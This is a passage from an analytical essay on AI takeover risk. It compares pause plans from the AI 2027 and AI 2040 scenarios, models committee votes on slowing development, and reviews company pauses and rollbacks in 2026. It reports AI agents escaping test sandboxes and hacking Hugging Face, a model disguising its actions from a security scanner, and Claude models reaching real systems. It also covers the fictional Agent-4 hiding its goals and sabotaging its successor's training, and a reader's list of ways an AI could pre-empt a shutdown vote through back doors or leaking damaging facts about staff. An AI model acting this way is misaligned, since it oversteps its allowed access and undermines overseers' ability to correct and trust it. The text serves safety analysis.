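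They disagree just as much about Plan C. Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, the lead author, put its takeover risk at about 70%, while Greenblatt puts it at about 20%. If Greenblatt's figures for the two plans are comparable, he would expect moving a president from Plan C to Plan A to reduce takeover risk only a little. Lifland puts the risk at about 50% for the Plan C story in the scenario and 60% in his supplement. That ten-point difference is as large as the one between Plans B and C in his table, so the order of the middle plans is not very certain.

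Published estimates of the odds of Plan A also differ. Hamamoto reports a range of 3–15% across five authors, while 80,000 Hours gives 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it". The looser wording may explain part of the gap. According to Hamamoto's figures, all five authors consider racing the most likely course. Larsen puts it at 50%, Kokotajlo and Romeo Dean at 30%, Greenblatt at 28% and Lifland at 25%.

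Plan A can still be a good target despite its low odds. Leverage depends on how far someone can move the odds, and going from 3% to 6% is worth as much as going from 40% to 43%. Plan A's odds may be harder to raise because it has so little support, or easier because so few people have tried.

### Careful leaders and careful choices

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in his exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. Even better numbers would be a flawed measure of leverage, because each is conditional on people attempting the plan, and people who attempt a cautious plan probably differ in other ways from people who race.

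Plan C shows how large this effect could be. Going from automated coding to AI capable of takeover takes about 1.1 years under Plan C, roughly five weeks longer than under racing, yet Lifland thinks Plan C is 15 points more likely to avoid takeover. Five more weeks of safety work probably can't explain all of that. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes that Plan C starts with "a responsible AI company is in the lead", whose leaders will make very large sacrifices to reduce the risk. Such leaders would probably also investigate warning signs sooner and spend more on safety, whether or not they slowed down.

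Suppose, as an invented example, that a careful company has a 40% chance of avoiding takeover if it slows down and 32% if it races, while a careless company that races has a 25% chance. Persuading the careful company to slow down adds eight percentage points. But if only careful companies slow down and only careless ones race, comparing the two groups suggests a gain of 15 points, because it includes the seven-point difference between careful and careless companies that race. Using eight points instead of 15 lowers the leverage from 0.75 points to 0.4.

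The same problem affects Plan A, since a president who lets Chinese inspectors into American datacentres is probably unusual in other ways too. But Plan A changes much more than timing. Lifland expects a million researcher-years of safety work under Plan A, compared with 200 under racing, and 200,000 times as much computing for safety research. More of Plan A's advantage than Plan C's therefore plausibly comes from the decision itself, so the Plan A estimate is probably a better guide to how much one decision can change the outcome.

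### The decisions that come afterwards

Plan A depends on six things going right. China has to agree, inspectors have to find nearly all the chips, regulators have to reject unsafe models, later presidents have to keep the deal, and governments have to pause again in the mid-2030s and judge correctly when to continue. If each step has an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, all six succeed only 26% of the time.

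*Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a similar first reaction from Marius Hobbhahn, who studies scheming in AI models. He felt that "too many low probability things have to go right". On reflection, he decided that this showed how hard the problem was and that Plan A was still the best plan available.

Lifland's 72% is an estimate for an attempt at Plan A, so it should already allow for things going wrong later, and multiplying it by 26% would count those failures twice. The 26% is more useful as a check on the 72%. For six independent steps to all succeed 72% of the time, each would need to succeed about 95% of the time, which seems very high for elections and arms control.

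The leverage of persuading the President also depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. If the 72% applied only after China had accepted a deal, and half of all American offers ended in refusal and a race, that leverage would halve to about 1.2 points.

But treating a plan as a chain of steps is too pessimistic if people can recover from a failure. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* criticises Google's April 2025 safety plan for depending on many conditions, and lists eight. It adds that a condition is easier to meet when there are several ways to meet it. If each of the six steps in Plan A had an independent backup that also worked 80% of the time, each step would succeed 96% of the time and all six would succeed 78% of the time. Greenblatt argues that Plan A is somewhat robust in this way, because verification and strong transparency would help even if governments did the rest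 badly.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that Plan A would work as written, because he expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. But he thinks trying it might still help by producing evidence that convinces world leaders to switch to a full shutdown. Choosing Plan A would then be valuable mainly because it kept a later choice open. That value depends on how likely leaders are to heed the evidence, and Soares thinks they are unlikely to.

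Some failures would leave no second chance. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the most likely way for Plan A to fail is that regulators approve a dangerous model they wrongly believe is safe, probably in the early years, when they have the least experience. His second worry is that the deal collapses, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan, and the race resumes with all the computers built in the meantime. On Lawfare's podcast, he guessed that 100 times as much compute would make research about ten times as fast. A failed slowdown could therefore lead to a faster race than the one it replaced.

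To prevent this, Plan A would let either country destroy the new datacentres if the deal broke down. Kokotajlo thinks the world would be no worse off than if they had never made a deal. If he is wrong, the option that looks cautious in 2029 could increase takeover risk in some scenarios, and a single average of 72% would not reflect that.

A slowdown also can't go on indefinitely. In Plan A, as Scott Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten, inspectors miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and the team calculates that a country hiding them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Governments therefore have to use the time well. The roughly ten tabletop exercises that started with the two countries interested in a deal went better on average than the team's others. But about two of them went roughly like this: governments restricted compute for several years without opening up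 the research and made little progress on alignment, then a new American administration let the companies go ahead, and misaligned AI took over. The benefit of the earlier president's caution depended on what their successor did.

### An AI that acts first

So far the calculation has treated the AI as passive while people decide. A reader of *AI 2027* objected to this in an online exchange with Kokotajlo. In the slowdown ending, the committee cuts the private channel between copies of Agent-4, and Agent-4 lets it happen. The reader asked why a superhuman hacker in charge of the company's security would do that. It could instead plant a back door in the network, leak embarrassing facts about committee members who favoured caution, or let a competitor steal its weights and later say that defending against another AI was too hard.

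Kokotajlo replied that he had considered the problem and decided not to change the story. He said Agent-4 might be excellent at AI research but not good enough at office politics to get its way. The committee might also decide out of Agent-4's sight and act before it could react. Trying to escape while people were still collecting evidence would be very risky for Agent-4.

The reader still objected that doing nothing is also risky for Agent-4 if the committee has a serious chance of voting to slow down, and that cutting the channel would take planning, programming and testing, which would be hard to hide from the system that guards the network. Kokotajlo conceded that the strategies were plausible, though he wasn't sure they were low-risk. None of them had come up in the team's war games, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. He called the reader's objection the best the team had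 received.

The reader's point about risk implies that campaigning for a slowdown could provoke the escape that the campaigners want to prevent. Suppose Agent-4 cares only about whether people stop it. Waiting fails if the committee votes to slow down, and acting early fails if someone catches it, so Agent-4 will act early whenever it thinks a vote to slow down is more likely than getting caught. If it saw a 30% chance of getting caught, a campaign that raised the chance of a slowdown from 20% to 40% could lead it to act early instead of waiting.

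In the formula, raising the chance of a cautious vote would then lower the chance that the vote comes in time. OpenBrain could prevent this by taking the model off security work before the debate begins, or by keeping the debate off any system the model can read, but it does neither.

The 2029 choice in *AI 2040* is less exposed to this problem because it involves weaker AI, but probably not immune. The OpenAI model in the Hugging Face incident could already break out of a test environment in 2026, although it was trying to get the test's answers, not to prevent its own shutdown.

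### One vote in ten

A member of a committee like OpenBrain's in *AI 2027* might one day vote on whether to slow down development because of a suspect model. *AI 2027* doesn't describe the committee's rules, so suppose that a slowdown needs six of the ten votes. One member's vote then decides the outcome only if exactly five of the other nine vote to slow down. If each of the nine is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others, this happens 24.6% of the time. If each votes to slow down with probability 0.3, it happens 7.4% of the time.

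That probability replaces the ten-point shift in the formula. The two endings of *AI 2027* correspond roughly to Plans C and D, which Lifland puts 15 points apart. If there is a 50% chance that the vote comes in time, one member's vote to slow down is worth about 1.8 points on an evenly divided committee and about 0.55 on a reluctant one. The first figure is more than twice the gain from making a president ten points more likely to choose Plan C.

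Real votes would not be independent, because the members read the same memo and face the same pressure. Suppose the committee is equally likely to be reluctant or worried. Each member favours a slowdown with probability 0.3 if the committee is reluctant and 0.7 if it is worried. Each member is still equally likely overall to vote either way, but the chance that one vote decides the outcome falls from 24.6% to about 12%.

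The rule for ties also matters. If five votes were enough to slow down, the chance that one member's vote is decisive on the reluctant committee would rise from 7.4% to 17%, and the chance that the committee slows down would rise from 4.7% to 15%. Whoever writes the rules, perhaps months before anyone suspects a model, could influence the result more than most of the people who later vote.

A member can also try to persuade the others. On the reluctant committee, a member who votes to slow down instead of to continue raises the chance of a slowdown from 2.5% to 9.9%. If the same member also has evidence that raises each colleague's chance of voting to slow down from 30% to 40%, the chance of a slowdown rises to 27%.

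## Would a company pause after finding that its model is misaligned?

These calculations assume that a committee meets and votes. In a real company, a few executives might decide within days, while their staff dispute the evidence.

A company can choose how much of its work to pause. It can pause one model and continue with the others, but it loses the work that model was doing. Pausing all its frontier training uses up some of its lead (the time a rival needs to reach its current level). If every leading company paused together, none would have to fall behind, but no company can arrange that alone.

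### Evidence, patches and dependence

OpenBrain's committee never sets a threshold for stopping, but a simple calculation can supply one. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, C the loss from pausing, and H the harm that pausing would prevent if the model is dangerous. Pausing is worthwhile when p × H > C, or p > C/H. Executives who consider the harm 20 times as bad as the pause should stop at any probability above 5%. The White House's threshold in the competing-AIs variant, "more likely than not", makes sense only if a pause is half as bad as the harm it prevents, which is hard to believe when that harm is an AI takeover.

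If a close rival would probably go on to cause the same harm, so that pausing prevents only a fifth of it, the threshold for pausing rises from 5% to 25%. Two companies with the same evidence could therefore reasonably choose differently if one has a longer lead. An executive who counts only the company's own losses will set the threshold too high, because most of the harm from a takeover would fall on other people.

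Executives may hope to avoid the choice by patching the model. Suppose, as an invented example, that they think there is a 30% chance that the model has hidden goals, and they retrain it to remove the warning signs. Retraining would remove the signs 95% of the time if they were a harmless quirk, and 80% of the time if the model had hidden goals, because the model would learn to hide those goals better. If the signs disappear, the chance of hidden goals falls only from 30% to about 27%, and the company has lost its best evidence of them.

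OpenAI had a similar problem in July 2026, though it involved a security fix instead of retraining. Staff cleaned up a compromised system after discovering that AI agents had escaped from a test environment, but the agents broke out again two days later without anyone noticing (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI shut the agents down only after they had hacked Hugging Face. It later conceded in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

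The more a company relies on its model for research, the more progress it loses by pausing. Suppose a company stops using its AI for two weeks and its researchers carry on alone. If the AI had been making research 1.5 times as fast, the company loses one week's worth of unaided progress. If the AI had been making research 50 times as fast, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, the company loses 98 weeks' worth. An older model could do some of the work, but a more capable model is generally both harder to give up and more dangerous if misaligned.

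### A prediction from 2024

This question was still hypothetical in 2024, when Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, discussed it in the post *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* He imagined a company whose AIs do nearly all of its intellectual work, and whose staff catch one of the AIs trying to escape. He doubted that this discovery would be enough to make the company stop.

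In his thought experiment, the people who want to continue have plausible replies. One escape attempt might be a fluke, or the AI might be imitating stories about escaping AIs from its training data. The AIs are extremely valuable, and competitors are close behind. The company can also train the model not to repeat the behaviour, then point out that it has stopped. Outsiders would struggle to tell who was right.

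The group has since planned for this outcome. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* is about reducing the danger when developers knowingly deploy scheming models, which pursue hidden goals while pretending to cooperate. It says such a developer might still plausibly devote a much larger share of its resources to the problem. But *Catching AIs red-handed*, also from Redwood, says developers might plausibly adopt a "catch-then-shut-down plan", in which they stop using any model that they catch trying to escape.

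Shlegeris's argument depends on how much the company already relies on its AI. A company that discovers the misalignment early, while people still do most of the research, gives up much less by pausing.

### Pressure to stop

A company that knows about a defect and carries on is usually in a worse legal position than one that didn't know. A safety team's memo could become evidence in a lawsuit, which gives executives a reason to act on it but also a reason to discourage staff from writing such memos. The threat of lawsuits did not lead Boeing to ground the 737 MAX after the first crash, and it is weakest for the worst outcomes, since nobody could sue after a takeover.

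Customers have reason to worry about a misaligned model, because businesses give AI agents access to their files and networks. A model that breaks out of its developer's test environment might also misbehave on a customer's network. But customers can move to a competitor if a pause delays the product they want, so they push a company towards safety only if they know about the problem and care about it more than the delay.

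Employees can refuse to work on a model, resign or voice their concerns publicly, but they don't always push for caution. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless he came back, and he did. Many employees also own shares whose value depends on the company's progress.

After the incidents of summer 2026, lawmakers of both American parties and state law enforcement officials called for new scrutiny and regulation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. But regulators' powers mostly concern products. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, the European Commission can have a general-purpose model withdrawn from the market, but a model that a company uses only for its own research may not be on the market. Agent-4 is a model of this kind, and so was the model that OpenAI paused.

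### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI announced on 20 July 2026 that it had paused internal deployment of a model because of how the model behaved in use. The company had built the model to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, it had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, while this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it.

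In one test, the user told the model to report its results only inside the company, but the benchmark's instructions said to publish them on a public site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spending about an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access before publishing the results. In another case, the model disguised its actions so that a security scanner would not block them. Individual steps could look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

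The model was misaligned in the sense that its habits differed from what OpenAI intended. But it seems to have been pursuing its assigned tasks, and in the scanner case it told the user that it was getting around the scanner. OpenAI's staff could see that the model had broken a rule and didn't need to determine its ultimate goals. Agent-4 hides its goals, so OpenBrain's evidence is much harder to interpret.

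OpenAI doesn't say when the pause began or how long it lasted. By 20 July it had been restoring access to the model for several weeks, so it probably started doing so in June. If the pause began after the announcement about the conjecture, it lasted a few weeks at most, but it could have begun earlier.

During the pause, OpenAI turned the failures it had observed into new tests. It found that its models remembered instructions less well during long sessions, and trained the model to do better. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. The user can look at what happened and let the model continue if the alarm was false.

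OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and the company judged everything the monitor missed to be low severity. The test was limited because the model may not misbehave the same way in a replay, and because it covered only the kinds of failure OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI then restored limited internal access and has reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since.

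This is evidence that a company will stop using a model without waiting for a disaster. But the case was unusually easy because few people had access, no customer was waiting for the model, and OpenAI had a good idea of how to fix the behaviour. OpenAI also chose when to tell the public, and did so after the model was back in use.

The fix didn't cover everything OpenAI was running. OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face on the day it published this account. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and did not cover all the training and testing in which models used tools.

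### Three more pauses in 2026

In late July, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, while smaller training runs and tests continued.

A separate slowdown concerned Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cybersecurity ability, the highest level in its safety policy. A model at this level could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI then paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI said Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so the pause was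 a response to the model's possible abilities rather than its behavior.

OpenAI paused again in September. On the 20th, an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as explaining that its safety case, the written argument that the work was safe enough, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) notes that this was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since announcing improved security in August.

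OpenAI resumed training without internet access on 1 October, eleven days after the escape, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out, and fixed the flaws they found.

| When | What OpenAI paused | Reason | Return to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring or early summer 2026 | Internal use of one long-running model | It kept getting around restrictions | Limited access, several weeks before 20 July |
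| Late July 2026 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face incident | After two weeks, but the largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August |
| August 2026 | Astra work that fell short of new security standards | Possible Critical ability in cybersecurity | Gradually, as each activity met the standards |
| September 2026 | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | An agent reached the live internet | 1 October |

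These pauses were expensive. OpenAI describes "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The company was also under commercial pressure. Liu Xiaojie (2026), writing in Chinese for the business news site Yicai, reports that OpenAI's revenue rose 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. These results disappointed investors. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was over $11.5 billion.

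So a close rival and impatient investors don't always prevent a pause. But two weeks is only about a quarter of OpenBrain's two-month lead, and Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the delay would affect later ones. Pausing long enough to redesign a model would be harder.

Liu also reports that some people online doubted the stated reason. They suggested that a company could use a safety pause to explain away a training run that had gone badly, since outsiders can't easily tell the difference. The security work and the later escape make that unlikely to be the whole explanation here. It is more reasonable to doubt the decision to resume, because OpenAI judges for itself whether it has done enough. In October, METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including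 one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. Reuters reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

The most interesting change is a rule for alarms. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Ambiguous evidence is therefore enough reason to pause under this rule, whereas in *AI 2027* it is an argument for carrying on.

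The rule works because the pause can be small and the question is narrow. Staff can find out whether an agent crossed a network boundary, and engineers can close the gap. With Agent-4, the question is whether a model that behaves well has hidden goals, and nobody has a test that could reliably answer it in 30 minutes or in two weeks. OpenAI could say in advance what it needed to repair before resuming, but OpenBrain might pause with no agreed way to decide when to restart, and the people who want to continue would have a stronger argument every week.

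### Anthropic's response to its test incidents

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026 in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 records of earlier sessions. The search missed some records, and in August, while gathering material for METR, the company found a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

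In all four cases, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) nevertheless treats the behaviour as misaligned. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The company then widened its search to about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

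The company responded mainly by investigating what had happened and informing those affected. A pause could not have interrupted the January incident, because nobody at the company knew about it until August. Even a strict promise to stop after a serious incident protects people only if someone notices the incident in time.

How a company explains an incident also affects what it does next. If the cause is a bad network setting, engineers can correct it and keep using the same model. But if the cause is the model's own habits, the model may be dangerous elsewhere too. Anthropic accepted both explanations in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), attributing the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both problems in documents published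 with earlier models, but knowing about them had not been enough to prevent the incidents.

A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, makes the configuration mistake look less important. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access as standard in these tests, which removes one route to harm but doesn't change how the model behaves when it has access.

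### Halting clauses in safety policies

Leading developers have written policies on when they will hold back a model. These should help with the decision, since executives can commit before they know which model they would have to stop. But the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind leave the companies a good deal of freedom.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model with "High" ability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model with "Critical" ability, the company must also have safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. This second requirement led to the Astra slowdown. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its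 requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The trigger in this framework is a model's capabilities, and evidence of misalignment is not enough by itself. If a model showed worrying signs but remained below the Critical level, OpenAI would have to decide whether to pause without a clear rule, as it did when it paused the long-running model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting the framework, and OpenAI says it now wants stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

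Anthropic has moved away from promising to pause even if its competitors don't. The original 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if a model's abilities outpaced its safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a policy that separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. TIME reported that the company still promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

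That position is coherent, and it matches the earlier calculation, in which a close rival raises the threshold for pausing. But it also makes the promise weakest in a close race, because a company can usually find some reason to doubt that it is ahead, particularly when it doesn't know what its rivals are running internally.

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI progress, whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. On 10 November 2026, the company said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met this threshold. It based the judgement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR, which had published its own estimate five days earlier, said the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

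A threshold that applies before there is clear proof of rapid acceleration is sensible, because a company that waits for proof may have little time left to prepare. But meeting the threshold does not commit the company to halting, and the company itself decides when the threshold has been met. METR's criticism suggests that an outside evaluator with access to internal data might have given a warning sooner.

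In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2024, Google DeepMind said it would put further deployment or development on hold, or take additional precautions, if a model reached a warning level before suitable safeguards were ready. The option of taking additional precautions leaves room to continue without a pause. In September 2025 the company extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could dangerously accelerate AI research. Such a review would be useful for a model like Agent-4 because it would happen before the company depended on the model.

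### Taking the choice out of one company's hands

Some people inside AI companies have begun to argue that the companies should not have to decide alone whether to pause. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not call for an immediate halt. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that developers may need to slow down as AI does more of the research and as monitoring becomes less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*).

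Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, supports both joint action by developers and government measures to change developers' incentives and help them coordinate. Detailed proposals are to follow. Government involvement would also help with a legal problem, since competitors who agree among themselves to hold back their products may be breaking competition law.

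In November, Amodei gave more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposes legislation that would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators working inside the company. The legislation would also let the government block risky training. A company that built a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

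Unlike a decision made after a warning, the waiting period would apply to every much stronger model, so nobody would first have to prove that a particular one was misaligned. It also covers internal use, where the danger begins in *AI 2027*. If OpenBrain had waited 90 days before giving Agent-4 any research to do, its safety team could have studied the model before the company depended on it. A model whose misalignment is well hidden might still pass every test, so the benefit would depend heavily on how the evaluators used the time.

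OpenBrain could hardly have adopted such a rule alone, because a 60-day wait would use up roughly its entire lead. An American law would make its domestic competitors wait too, but China's DeepCent could use the time to catch up. The wait would be easier to defend if China adopted a similar rule or if America's lead were much longer than two months.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage. The worry has some basis. A large company can afford risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a small one trying to catch up, and Anthropic was preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed the plan.

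But some parts of the plan would not favour Anthropic. A wait before using a much stronger model would first affect whichever company was ahead, and a government power to block training could be used against Anthropic. Restricting the rules to the few companies that train frontier models would also reduce the burden on small companies. Sacks's objection is a good reason to examine who would have to comply, but it doesn't resolve the employees' concern that a company which pauses alone may lose its place.

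Under Amodei's plan, officials deciding whether to block a training run would face the same uncertain evidence as executives do now, and they would depend on the company for much of their information about the model. They wouldn't lose revenue by stopping the run, though they might worry about losing to China.

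## Can a developer go back to an earlier model?

Officials or executives who stop a dangerous model have to decide what the company will use instead. If they go back to an earlier model, the company's researchers still have an AI to work with, and in principle they lose only the progress made since that version. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* depends on such a rollback.

### How OpenBrain goes back

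After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain locks the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 have been using to exchange thoughts. The copies now have to send each other English messages in an office chat program, where weaker models can read everything. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect this to expose old lies, because copies that can't coordinate have to invent new lies to maintain the old ones. The safety team collects the lies and uses them to train a lie detector. The company already had lie detectors, but staff ignored them because they raised so many false alarms.

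OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it five times its previous expertise and makes groupthink less likely. The researchers isolate frozen copies of Agent-4 from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, and ask each one the same questions about Agent-4's research. The copies all claim that the work is too complicated for people to understand, but when pressed on the details, the copies contradict each other.

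The researchers learn from the contradictions that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read an AI's internal activity. It had hidden the method so that it could pass its own goals to the next model. OpenBrain's leaders finally shut Agent-4 down and restart Agent-3 and other older models to continue the work.

For the longer term, OpenBrain trains a new model, Safer-1, starting from Agent-2's pretraining, the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The team leaves out neuralese and automatically paraphrases Safer-1's English reasoning, which makes it harder for the model to hide messages in its word choice. For large tasks, different copies of the model handle planning, explaining the plan and carrying it out.

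Safer-1 speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, so it would need three and a half months to do what Agent-4 does in one. By December 2027, DeepCent has caught up with OpenBrain. In January 2028, OpenBrain has Safer-2, which is both aligned and readable and is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October 2027.

### Help from the suspect

Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a footnote that Agent-4 helps to train Safer-1. OpenBrain uses Agent-4 because AI research has become so fast that people have little chance of keeping up without help, and because it thinks it can keep Agent-4 under control. The training presumably happens in October, before the shutdown, when the company already suspects Agent-4 of sabotaging alignment research.

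Agent-4 now has a part in building its successor, which weakens the plan considerably because Agent-4 wants the successor to share its goals. It could hide a flaw in the training code, slip something into the training data, or recommend a method that it knows will fail. The outside researchers checking its work might catch some of this, but Agent-4 is better at AI research than they are.

OpenBrain has some protection, because it assumes that Safer-1 will be misaligned and reads its thoughts to catch any plotting. The team then finds a new training method for Safer-2 by training many models, reading their reasoning and seeing how each one falls short. But both steps depend on the written reasoning being an accurate record of what the model is doing. If Agent-4 had corrupted that record, the team could have spent November learning the wrong lessons from Safer-1.

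OpenBrain could have used only Agent-3 for the work. The work would have gone more slowly, and Agent-3 has its own faults, but it isn't plotting against the company.

### What has to be true

A rollback works only if the earlier model is safe enough to use, runs on the company's current systems, and is capable of the work. Staff must also be able to check or discard the code and data that the later model produced, and no copies of the later model can remain in use elsewhere.

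Even then, going back takes time. Suppose a developer has a two-month lead, pauses for one month, and then needs two months to regain the capability it gave up. After three months, it is back where it started. Its rival reached that level after two months and has had another month to move ahead, so the developer is now a month behind:

new lead = old lead − pause − time to regain the lost capability = 2 − 1 − 2 = −1 month

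If the developer rebuilds during the pause, it saves a month and the two companies end up tied. OpenBrain does roughly this when it investigates Agent-4 and trains Safer-1 in the same month.

OpenBrain also gets help that no company could arrange alone. In November, the President effectively shuts down the advanced AI projects of five trailing American companies and has most of their compute sold to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. American cyberattacks, and the threat of them, slow DeepCent by about 25%. In the worked example, a rival at 75% of its normal speed would make 2.25 months of progress in three months, so the developer would finish about a week behind. Without such help, a real company would probably lose more ground to its rivals by rolling back than OpenBrain does.

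The time to regain lost capability also depends on how much of the later model's work the company throws away. Researchers could repeat the work faster if they remembered which ideas had succeeded, but executives would still have a strong reason to keep the original work, and perhaps to keep asking Agent-4 for help.

### Two returns to GPT-4o

OpenAI has restored a version of GPT-4o twice, once to undo a bad update and once because users wanted the model back.

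On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the release was complete on Friday, 25 April, and that by Sunday staff could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

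This rollback was unusually easy because the previous version had been in use until that week, and people had had only a few days to get used to the new one. OpenAI also didn't need to know exactly what had gone wrong, since restoring the old version removed all of the update's changes at once. These included a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company's early assessment was that they had done the damage together.

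Recognising the problem was harder. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and the model did well in other tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised that behaviour problems could block future launches even when the measurements looked good.

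OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra fits that promise. It held the model back because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and would push ahead without asking permission. Leaving users with the model they already have is much easier than taking a new one away. But a company that cancels a release may still use the model internally.

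The other return to GPT-4o came in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5. Willison (2025) noted that the older models disappeared from a user's account as soon as it received the new one. After complaints, Sam Altman said that GPT-4o would come back for paying users. By 12 August it was available to all of them by default, and Altman promised plenty of notice if the company ever withdrew it.

OpenAI (2026) later explained that some users had wanted more time to move their work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, by which time only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day. Business and education customers could keep it in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

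OpenAI could restore the model within days because it still had a working copy and enough computers to run it. The episode also shows how strongly some people object when a company takes away a model they rely on, in this case an older one. If a company withdrew its newest model because of hidden misalignment, similar pressure could push it to restore a dangerous model, especially if the model had seemed helpful and the evidence against it was technical.

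Neither case tests whether a company could return to a much weaker model for its own research. ChatGPT's users lost a conversational style they liked, whereas OpenBrain's researchers lose most of their speed.

### Traits that pass through training data

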